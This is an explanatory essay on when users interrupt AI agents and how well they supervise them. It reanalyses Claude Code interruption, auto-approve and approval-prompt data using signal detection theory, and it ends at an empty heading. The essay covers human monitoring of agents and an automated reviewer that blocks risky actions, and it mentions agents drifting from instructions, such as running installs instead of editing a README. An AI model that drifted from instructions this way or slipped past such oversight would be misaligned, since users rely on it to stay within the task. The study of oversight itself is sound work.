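# How expertise, familiarity and attitudes affect when people interrupt AI agents

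## What makes an interruption early, late, right or wrong

An AI agent uses tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser, to take a series of actions toward a goal. The person who sets the goal can usually stop the agent before it finishes. Stopping an agent that has gone wrong may save hours of work or prevent irreversible damage, but stopping one that is doing well wastes time and may end work that would have succeeded. People differ in how readily they step in, perhaps partly because of what they know. Novices are often thought both to stop agents that are doing well and to miss real errors. Testing that view requires a clear account of what makes an interruption correct and what makes it early.

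### Agents at work and how people supervise them

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops and reports back. During a turn, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. Agents tended to begin a turn by reading and searching, and moved on to edits and build commands later. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, though one in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or longer. In one session, a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project to its readers, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and resent the request word for word.

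A web agent works in a browser by clicking, typing and choosing from menus. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people completed web tasks with an agent that they could pause, override and resume. One agent picked a location filter before it had completed the product search. Agents also overlooked stated requirements, such as a price limit on shoes. Participants sometimes realised only while watching that they had left something out of the request, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. In the toothpaste case, the agent had followed its instructions, but the user still had a good reason to interrupt. Someone who checked the purchase only against the written request would wrongly score that interruption as needless. A deviation is therefore a point where the agent's work departs either from what the user wants or from what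 is correct.

The most cautious way to supervise an agent is to approve each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product, and the testers had less to lose than developers do because they were not working on their own code. Even so, the result suggests that a person can approve every action without examining many of them.

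Users can instead turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each action, then watch the work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Claude Code now usually works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in recent versions start in a mode where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions before they run. Manual approval was still the default when Anthropic collected the data for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its main study of interruptions.

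The remaining option is to let the turn finish and review the result. A correction, rejection or failure report that the user sends at that point is called pushback. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted in 4.5% of Claude Code turns and pushed back after 45.7%. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, instead counts interruption as a form of pushback. The distinction matters for questions about timing because pushback in the narrower sense can come only after the agent has stopped.

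Approval and interruption can also overlap. Some coding agents write a plan and then ask permission to carry it out. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, the step from planning to execution made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users who stop an agent at this step have read its plan and disliked it before the agent has changed any code.

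### What the supervisor knows

"Experience" can refer to at least four kinds of knowledge. Tool experience is how much a person has used a given agent, or agents in general. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject. Programming skill is the ability to read, write and test code, and codebase familiarity is knowledge of a particular body of code, including its structure and history. These are easy to conflate because a senior engineer often has all four.

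Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) distinguishes expertise at a task from programming skill. In one example, an accountant who has never used Python asks an agent for a script that reconciles accounts by checking two sets of financial records against each other. She cannot program, but she knows every rule the script must enforce, and she catches the unusual month-end case that it mishandles. Anthropic classes her as an expert at this task, and a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust as a beginner at Rust.

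Whether the accountant can catch a deviation depends on where it appears. If the agent announces that it will match payments by amount alone, she can stop it before it writes any code, because she knows that two customers can owe the same sum. If the plan is sound but the code drops every row whose date it cannot read, an engineer who knows nothing of accounting might see the error at once, while the accountant would have to notice it in the totals. If the totals happen to agree, she faces a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks and gives no outward sign of failure. Both of them might miss a third mistake, in which the script writes its columns in a new order while an older program elsewhere in the company depends on the old order. Someone familiar with the codebase would know about that dependency. Experience with the tool would also help the accountant, for instance by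 teaching her that a long silence from this agent usually means a slow installation and not a crash.

Studies do not always measure these kinds of knowledge separately. In Anthropic's study, a model rates users' expertise from the transcript, based on how precisely they frame their directions, what they ask the agent to verify, and whether they tend to correct the agent or the reverse. In its example of an expert session, the user shows deep knowledge of the codebase, so the rating mixes domain expertise with codebase familiarity. The rating also depends partly on corrections, which are close to the behaviour that researchers might want to use it to predict.

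General attitudes are separate from knowledge. One such attitude is propensity to trust, a person's readiness to rely on automated systems before having experience with a given one. Two accountants with the same knowledge could differ in this readiness, so one might stop the agent on a suspicion that the other would ignore.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a standard way in psychology to separate what people can perceive from how readily they act on it. It began with experiments in which listeners had to say whether a faint tone was present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems. For a user watching an agent, there are four possible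 outcomes.

| | User interrupts | User lets the agent continue |
|---|---|---|
| The turn contains a deviation | Hit | Miss |
| The turn contains no deviation | False alarm | Correct non-intervention |

Let H, the hit rate, be the share of turns with a deviation that the user interrupts, and let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of sound turns that the user interrupts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Two measures follow:

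d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the person tells deviations from correct work. It is 0 when the person cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence of trouble the person needs before interrupting. It is 0 for someone who leans toward neither interrupting nor waiting, negative for someone quick to interrupt and positive for someone slow to interrupt.

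An invented example shows why both are necessary. Two users each supervise 10,000 turns, 5% of which contain a deviation. Any turn a user does not interrupt goes through. User A has H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, and user B has H = 0.20 and F = 0.08.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 500 deviations | 400 | 100 |
| Misses | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms, out of 9,500 sound turns | 475 | 760 |
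| All interruptions | 875 | 860 |
| Share of turns interrupted | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Share of interruptions that were warranted | 46% | 12% |
| d′ | 2.49 | 0.56 |
| c | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Users A and B both interrupt about 9% of turns, the same rate Anthropic reports for experienced users of Claude Code, but A catches four in five deviations and B catches one in five. The interruption rate alone doesn't measure accuracy because it adds hits and false alarms together, and very different mixtures of the two can give the same total.

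Although A is a good supervisor, more than half of A's interruptions stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Sound turns outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If deviations occurred in 20% of turns, the same supervisor would interrupt 20% of turns and be right in 80% of those cases. A person who moves on to harder tasks may therefore interrupt more often, and more often correctly, without getting better at spotting trouble. The 5% deviation rate is only for illustration, and the amount of pushback in real sessions suggests that deviations in the broad sense are much more common.

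Suppose a user C has the same sensitivity as A but a criterion of 0. C catches 89% of deviations and interrupts 11% of sound turns. Overall, C interrupts about 15% of turns, and only 31% of those interruptions are warranted. That percentage is higher for A, but C misses about half as many deviations. Which user is the better supervisor depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Under the standard model, A's criterion would be ideal if a miss were about seven times as bad as a false alarm; if misses are worse than that, A should interrupt more readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, concludes that a test that scores only hits favors users who are suspicious.

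Novices are commonly thought to stop more sound agents and miss more real errors than experts do. A difference in criterion cannot explain both, because people who need less evidence before they step in make more false alarms but fewer misses, and people who need more evidence do the reverse. If both are true, novices must have lower sensitivity. If only one is true, the cause could be caution or boldness. The right remedy depends on the cause. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who detect fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and the remedies that researchers derived from this finding would not work if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

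Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands has the same problem. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but without a matching false-alarm rate we can't tell whether they had stopped seeing the danger or had stopped refusing things. As a rough overall estimate, if they refused harmless prompts about as often as ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind (3% of the time), d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5. The testers would then have been poor at telling dangerous commands from routine ones and very reluctant to refuse.

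The measures have two limits. First, Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread for signals and for noise, and that this assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no responses. Second, a user can notice a deviation without interrupting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats intervention as a process separate from monitoring, and a user who sees a deviation may well wait until the turn is over to raise it. An analyst who looks only at interruptions would wrongly count this as a miss.

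People sometimes interrupt an agent even when they don't think it has made a mistake. When Anthropic had a model sort the reasons for interruptions in Claude Code, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user had already received enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. A user who stops an agent because they already have the answer has made no mistake, but a scoring method that only checks whether the agent erred would count the interruption as a false alarm.

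### Early and late interruptions

Scoring whole turns leaves out the fact that a user can stop an agent at any moment. The closest statistical theory is quickest change detection, which concerns streams of observations whose behavior changes at an unknown point. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives the aim as detecting the change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms, which are alarms raised before the change. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the average of a noisy signal rises slightly at observation 500. A low alarm threshold would detect the rise much sooner, but it would also cause a false alarm at observation 112. Speed alone therefore doesn't show that a user is skilled at interrupting, since a user could be fast by stopping the agent at everything.

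The timing of an interruption is the delay between when the agent starts to deviate and when the user steps in. This is different from how far the task has progressed. Suppose two tasks each have 20 steps. In the first, the agent errs at step 2 and the user stops it at step 6. In the second, the agent errs at step 15 and the user stops it at step 16. The second interruption comes later in the task, but the delay is one step instead of four. Guo and colleagues record where in a task people took control, which helps describe styles of supervision but doesn't show the delay.

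It can be hard to tell when a fault began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. A model annotated the runs, so the exact positions should be treated with some caution. The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before a visible symptom was a further 67% of the run's length. Human annotators had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these the fault had entered before that point. A user who stopped a run like these at the first visible symptom would be prompt relative to the symptom but very late relative to the fault.

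In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. A supervisor who knew enough to recognise that evidence could have stepped in before the symptom appeared. A silent defect may produce no symptom to wait for. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the hidden error.

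A short delay between an error and an interruption is not always good, because agents often correct themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working in desktop applications and on the web. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the errors in one benchmark's desktop and browser tasks, in a median of two steps, and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks, in a median of three. The slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. In one flight search, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened the airline's site to resume the search. Stopping it at step 4 would have counted as a hit with a delay of one step, but might have saved very little.

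Users may stop an agent early out of foresight or impatience. A user with foresight recognises an error that the agent will not repair, or sees an irreversible one coming. Guo and colleagues describe participants who stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially where a mistake would have been irreversible. Strict scoring would count these stops as false alarms, but some may have been the best decisions in the study. An impatient user stops an agent that would have corrected its error within a few steps.

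Researchers can seldom tell the two apart from the record of a session, because once the user has stopped the agent, nobody can observe what it would have done next. A researcher could restore the agent to the moment of the stop and let it continue, or could plant errors whose onset and consequences are known in advance. Prediction from the record is a weaker substitute. Duan and colleagues built a system to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover, and it scored only 73 to 74 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recovery and failure to recover.

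How long a user should wait before interrupting also depends on the agent. On the desktop and browser tasks, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of their errors, while agents running on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%. Stopping the agent at its first error would have been easier to justify with the older model, and a user who got used to doing so would have needed to wait somewhat longer with the newer one.

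## Experience with the agent and the rate of interruptions

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, even though they also gave it more freedom. New users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Newer users ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and the share rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

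These figures link the rate of interruptions to one personal trait, experience with the tool, but don't measure accuracy. They show that the user stopped the agent before a turn ended, but not how this related to any deviation, because Anthropic did not record when or whether the agent had begun to deviate.

### The users behind the figures

The study, published in February 2026, drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. Anthropic could compare users by experience only in Claude Code, and it included all interactive use by people who had signed up after September 19, 2025.

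Because of that starting date, the oldest eligible accounts were only about five months old when the study appeared, so their owners would have needed about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750. The most experienced users in the study were therefore very heavy users of a fairly new product. There is also less data at that level of experience, and Anthropic noted that the interruption rate might already be levelling off.

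Readers have disagreed about whether the rise is large, and it can correctly be described either way. The rate nearly doubled, with four extra interruptions in every 100 turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", since more than 90% of their turns still ran without an interruption.

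Anthropic's published reasons for interrupting do not explain why experienced users interrupt more, because they pool all users and the five published categories cover only about two-thirds of interruptions. In the sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections, and 5% came from users who had changed their requirements partway through. The extra interruptions by experienced users would suggest closer attention to the work if they were mostly corrections, but not if they mostly came from users who had seen all they needed or lost patience.

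### The argument for active monitoring

Anthropic reads the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Experienced users let the agent run without approval in more of their sessions.
2. People who turned on auto-approve and then stopped paying attention would seldom interrupt.
3. Experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns than new users do.
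4. Many experienced users must therefore be watching the agent while it works.

There is little reason to doubt the measured trends in auto-approval and interruptions. The assumption that inattentive users don't interrupt is plausible but has some exceptions. For example, a developer can return from lunch, find the agent stuck and stop it without having watched it work.

A larger problem with the conclusion is that both trends are averages over many users and sessions, so they don't show whether the interruptions happened in auto-approved sessions. Experienced users who still approve every action could be doing much of the interrupting, while those who auto-approve aren't watching the agent.

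The argument also doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely than new ones. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns has clearly not stopped supervising, and Anthropic concludes only that such users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". Comparing the two groups would require knowing how closely new users watch, and a new user who reads each approval prompt carefully may never need to interrupt.

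Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts for when their intervention is needed". An interruption rate alone can't support this claim, because it doesn't show whether people interrupt when they need to. Where researchers have measured accuracy, experience with agentic tools did not predict whether people caught defects.

### Corrections made at the approval prompt

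Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the old default, manual approval, in which the agent asked permission before every file write and shell command. A user who saw that the agent was about to edit the wrong file could refuse at the prompt. On auto-approve, the same user would have to interrupt the agent. Switching from manual approval to auto-approve could therefore raise the interruption rate even if people watch just as closely and object to the same things.

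Users seldom refuse any single permission prompt. Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in August 2026 and 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But a turn can contain several prompts. If users refused 3% of prompts independently, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 6% in a turn with two prompts and 14% in a turn with five. Both figures exceed the four-point rise in interruptions. Real refusals probably cluster in turns where the agent is going wrong, which would lower these figures, but users could still correct the agent by refusing prompts instead of interrupting often enough to affect the interruption rate.

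Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve most of them. But Anthropic believes many people approve them without reading. By contrast, it notes, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. If new users approve prompts out of habit, their low interruption rate doesn't mean they are supervising in other ways.

How much the prompts distort the comparison depends on whether refusals count as interruptions. Baumann and colleagues evidently count some refusals, since they include users who stopped the agent when it asked them to approve a plan. If Anthropic also counted refusals at permission prompts, the 5% would already include new users' objections, and this explanation would be much weaker. But Anthropic seems to count refusals separately, since it writes that users who approve each action "rarely need to interrupt".

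Other coding tools also fail to distinguish refusals from interruptions. A bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *Interrupted terminal tool result can't distinguish “cancelled at approval prompt” vs “cancelled mid-execution”*, describes a single message for commands the user refused to start and commands the user stopped partway through. Anyone counting interruptions from that message would count refusals too.

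Interruption counts leave out some corrections. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user can type a message while the agent is working, and the agent will receive it when the current tool calls finish and can adjust within the same turn. Pressing Esc stops the agent at once. A user can correct the agent midway with either method, but only pressing Esc interrupts it. Experience could raise or lower the count, since a practised user is more likely to know about both methods.

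### How much the shift to auto-approve could explain

A calculation can show what would have to be true for the change in settings to explain the whole rise. It is an illustration, because Anthropic did not publish separate interruption rates for auto-approved and other sessions.

Let a be the percentage of turns that users interrupt in auto-approved sessions, and m the percentage in all other sessions. Assume that neither rate changes with experience and that all sessions have the same number of turns. New users run 20% of their sessions on auto-approve and experienced users run 40%, which gives two equations:

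0.2a + 0.8m = 5

0.4a + 0.6m = 9

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.2(a − m) = 4, so a must exceed m by 20 points. The only solution is a = 21 and m = 1, which means users would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others.

A gap that wide seems unlikely, although it could occur if people made nearly all their corrections at approval prompts. Smaller gaps would still explain part of the rise. The table keeps the new users' overall rate at 5% and varies how much more often people interrupt auto-approved turns.

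| Interruption rate on auto-approve, relative to other sessions | Auto-approved turns interrupted | Other turns interrupted | Predicted rate for experienced users | Points of the 4-point rise explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.3% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 0.8 |
| 5 times | 13.9% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 2.2 |
| 10 times | 17.9% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 3.2 |
| 21 times | 21% | 1% | 9% | 4.0 |

The shift in settings explains about a fifth of the rise if people interrupt auto-approved turns twice as often as other turns, and a little over half if they interrupt them five times as often.

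The result is sensitive to the assumption about session length. If auto-approved sessions had twice as many turns as the rest, they would make up a third of new users' turns and 57% of experienced users' turns. No pair of fixed rates could then produce the whole rise, because m would have to be slightly negative. The inputs are also approximate, since the 20% is for all users with fewer than 50 sessions and the 5% is for users with around 10.

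The assumption most likely to fail is that the interruption rate outside full auto-approve stays constant. Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about certain kinds of command, and Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. If people add these rules as they gain experience, their sessions outside full auto-approve will contain fewer prompts, and more of their objections will become interruptions. The loss of prompts could then explain more of the rise than the table suggests.

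The rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% is weaker evidence of growing trust than it would be if users had chosen a setting at the start. Under the old default, every new user started with approval prompts, and anyone who preferred to work without them had to find the setting first. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may reflect people configuring the product to suit preferences they already had.

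### Harder tasks and longer turns

Anthropic suggests in a footnote that experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Its data support part of this explanation. Across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, people interrupted more often as their goals became more complex.

On the API, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Harder tasks could therefore lead people to use auto-approve more and also give them more reason to interrupt, which would produce both trends even if the users themselves had not changed.

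Separate evidence suggests that people bring harder tasks to an AI system the longer they have used it. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations with its Claude models in February 2026. For each additional year since a user signed up, their prompts required almost one more year of schooling to understand. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 points after further controls for model, type of use and country. Beyond choosing different tasks, longer-standing users therefore seem either to use Claude better or to differ from newer users in some lasting way. The analysis did not measure interruptions, so it can't show whether better supervision is part of their advantage.

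Longer turns could by themselves raise the share of turns that users interrupt. Suppose a user has the same small chance of interrupting in every minute of agent work. If that chance adds up to 5% over one turn, it adds up to about 9% over a turn 1.8 times as long. Experienced users would then need to give the agent only moderately longer tasks to produce the whole rise.

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted more often after asking the agent to write or change code than after asking it to explain or test code. Those requests also led to longer turns, averaging 6.3 minutes compared with 3.5, so this comparison can't separate the effect of turn length from that of the kind of work. An interruption rate per minute of agent work, calculated separately for easy and hard tasks, would be more informative than a rate per turn.

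### Users who gave up

The people with 750 sessions are those who kept using Claude Code. Their average interruption rate can differ from that of new users even if no individual's rate changes. In an extreme case, half of new users might interrupt 1% of turns and the other half 9%, for an average of 5%. If everyone in the first group then left, the remaining users would average 9%, and a chart of interruptions against experience would look as though people had learned to interrupt more.

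Departures could also hide a real increase in interruptions. People who constantly have to stop an agent are probably frustrated with it, and if they leave, the remaining users will interrupt less on average than the original group did. Anthropic found that people rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Abandoning a session is different from abandoning the product, but the figures make it likely that the users who stay are not a random selection. Anthropic raises the same problem in *Learning curves* and adds that early adopters may have been more technical from the start.

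Following the same people from their first session would remove most of this uncertainty, because researchers could check whether those who reached 750 sessions were already interrupting 9% of turns in their tenth.

### Interruptions and pushback outside Anthropic's data

SWE-chat offers a check from outside Anthropic on how often people interrupt. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns there. The rate varied only from 3.5% to 5.2% between sessions where the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the committed code, and it stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

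The sample consists of 589 users who had installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and were working in public repositories. They are early adopters of a new developer tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The sample doesn't include private company code. It also leaves out sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent had done, because the logs become public only when the user commits some code. The data may therefore miss interruptions in which a user stops a hopeless attempt and starts again elsewhere.

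Although these users are keen, their interruption rate is closer to that of Anthropic's new users than to that of its experienced ones. Shorter turns may be part of the reason. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat, compared with about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, and people have less reason to stop an agent that is about to finish anyway. The missing sessions may also lower the rate. Baumann and colleagues do not break down interruptions by the user's experience, so their data cannot be used to test the rise from 5% to 9%. They do show that a group of keen users can have a rate well below 9%.

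The pushback rate of 45.7% is less certain than the interruption rate. A small language model decided which messages were pushback, and it agreed with human annotators on 79 of 100 test cases. It was also told to count a change of mind as a correction, so the rate does not measure how often the agent went wrong.

Even allowing for these errors, Baumann and colleagues recorded about ten times as much pushback as interruption. Most correction happens after the agent has stopped, so an interruption rate doesn't include it. This suggests another possible explanation for Anthropic's result. If new users pushed back at the SWE-chat rate and then, with experience, made about one in eleven of those corrections during the turn instead of after it, their interruption rate would rise by four percentage points. Raising the same objections earlier could save work, but it would not mean that users had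 become better at noticing errors. A study could detect this shift by tracking both pushback and interruptions as users gained experience.

### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in Anthropic employees' Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which seems to contradict the trend among Anthropic's customers. But Anthropic reports that the agent's success rate on the employees' most challenging tasks doubled over the same months.

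One result is the number of interventions per session, and the other is the share of turns that users interrupted. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, a typical Claude Code session had about four turns. At a rate of 9%, a session of that length would contain fewer than 0.4 interruptions. Employees may run longer sessions than most people, but 5.4 interventions per session almost certainly includes much more than stopping the agent, probably ordinary follow-up messages as well. A user could send fewer messages per session and still interrupt a larger share of turns.

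The employees gained experience during those months, but the product and its models also improved. When an agent makes fewer mistakes, all users, experienced or not, need to correct it less. The fall is therefore good evidence that people at Anthropic needed to step in less often to get results, but it is weak evidence about how practice affects the way people supervise an agent.

Better models also complicate the comparison among customers, because a person's 750th session often uses a newer model than their 10th. If newer models give people less to correct, they would tend to lower experienced users' interruption rate, so the observed rise may understate the effect of experience or of harder tasks.

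### After the change of default

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic review of actions, did not exist when Anthropic gathered its data on experience. Anthropic introduced it as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users in July. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to opt in then, but the default now covers interactive terminal sessions on every plan and provider.

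In the earlier comparison, new users in 2025 began with approval prompts and had to choose to turn them off. Since the change, most new users begin without routine prompts, while people who had already set another default generally keep it unless they accept an offer to switch. Experienced users may therefore be more likely than new ones to approve each action by hand. If users make corrections at approval prompts instead of interrupting, the old pattern could reverse, with new users interrupting more than experienced ones for reasons that have little to do with skill.

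Auto mode also differs from the full auto-approve of the earlier study. The reviewing model blocks some risky actions before the user can object, and the agent then usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which could leave more misunderstandings for the user to correct by interrupting. Interruption rates from before and after August 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, even for sessions without permission prompts.

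Researchers could use the staggered change to test the competing explanations. If new users seldom interrupted in 2025 because they were refusing actions at the prompt, their interruption rate should have jumped after August 14 on the affected plans and changed much less among new Enterprise users who stayed on manual approval. If people learn to monitor through practice, new users should still interrupt less than experienced users working in the same mode on similar tasks.

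The interruption rate in SWE-chat did not change much through September, which is some preliminary evidence against a strong effect of approval prompts. However, its users are early adopters, many of whom may have turned off the prompts long before August, and the data include only a few weeks under the new default.

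## Knowledge of the subject matter

A person can use a coding agent for months and still know little about the task it is working on. The largest study of the effects of such knowledge is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It relates people's apparent expertise at the task to how much the agent does and how the session ends. It does not measure the timing or accuracy of interruptions, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

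### Expertise and how sessions end

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. Each rating applies to a single task, so the same engineer can be rated an expert in one session and a novice in the next.

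Each prompt set off about 5 agent actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Part of this gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic held constant the type of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

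The model also classified each session by whether it had achieved what the user wanted. To count as a verified success, a session also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as troubled if the transcript showed clearly that something had gone wrong.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
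| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

These rates come from comparing sessions that match on kind of work, task value, month, subject and whether the user is a software worker. By these measures, most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject helps nearly as much as mastery.

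### Software workers and other professions

The model inferred users' occupations in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names, project context and vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a software job. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups had a verified success rate within seven percentage points of the software workers' rate, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic notes that this may be because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

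Anthropic concludes that the ability to steer the agent comes more from knowing the subject than from knowing how to code. But it uses occupation as a stand-in for programming skill, and many scientists and financial analysts can program, especially, perhaps, those who choose a coding agent. Such a rough measure tends to make a real difference look smaller. The expertise rating could instead exaggerate the effect of expertise, because it draws on the user's conduct in the same session whose success Anthropic wants to explain.

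*MUSE* (2026), a study of a tool for steering data-science agents, also found no clear effect of technical background. Six participants with more than five years of computer science training or agent-development experience finished their tasks in about 18 minutes on average, while the other nine took about 22. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 15 is too small to rule out an effect. Completion time also doesn't measure how well people catch errors, and in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who rated their Python skills higher did oversee the agent more effectively.

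### Quitting and redirecting

Anthropic calls a troubled session abandoned if it produced no code and the model judges that it failed. This definition therefore excludes a user who gives up on 500 lines of broken code, but includes one who tried ten different instructions and never got any code.

This definition covers failed sessions that produced code as well as those that produced none. About 40% of novices' troubled sessions failed completely, and roughly half of those failures produced no code. Among users rated intermediate or above, about 20% of troubled sessions failed completely, and between a quarter and just over a third of those failures produced no code. Novices had higher rates of both kinds of failure, but the difference was much larger for failures without code.

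Novices therefore appear to quit more often than other users. The figures don't show that novices quit more often than they redirect the agent, because Anthropic reports no rate of redirection and 60% of novices' troubled sessions still ended in at least partial success.

Users need more knowledge of the subject to redirect an agent than to quit. If an agent writes an accounts script whose totals don't match the bank statement, anyone can see that it has failed. An accountant may realise that the script has left out bank fees and tell the agent to include them. Someone without that knowledge can only say that the totals are still wrong, and may reasonably give up after a few attempts. Quitting can be the better decision if the job is small enough to do by hand.

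Either response can involve an interruption:

| | While the agent is working | After the turn has ended |
|---|---|---|
| User redirects | Interrupts and gives a new instruction | Sends a correction as pushback |
| User quits | Interrupts and leaves | Reads the result and leaves |

A count of interruptions combines the two cases in the first column, and Anthropic's abandonment rate combines the two in the bottom row. Novices could therefore have a high abandonment rate whether they interrupt often, seldom or about as much as anyone else.

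### What the results imply for interruptions

Anthropic's main report doesn't give interruption rates by level of expertise, and its other results suggest reasons why experts might interrupt either more or less often. Experts' turns contain more actions, which gives them more opportunities to interrupt. If users had a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they would interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and 11% of twelve-action turns. But experts also run into trouble less often, and precise directions should leave the agent less room to misunderstand. Experts could therefore have less reason to interrupt at each action but still interrupt a larger share of turns.

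Stopping an agent shortens its turn, but this can explain only a little of the gap between novices and experts in the number of actions. If novices gave the agent turns of 12 actions and stopped one in ten of them at the first action, their average would still be about 11.

Judging by the recovery figures, experts seem better at getting a faltering session back on course, which could make their interruptions more useful. But they could have the same recovery rate without ever interrupting, by letting each turn finish and then pushing back.

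### A rating that depends on corrections

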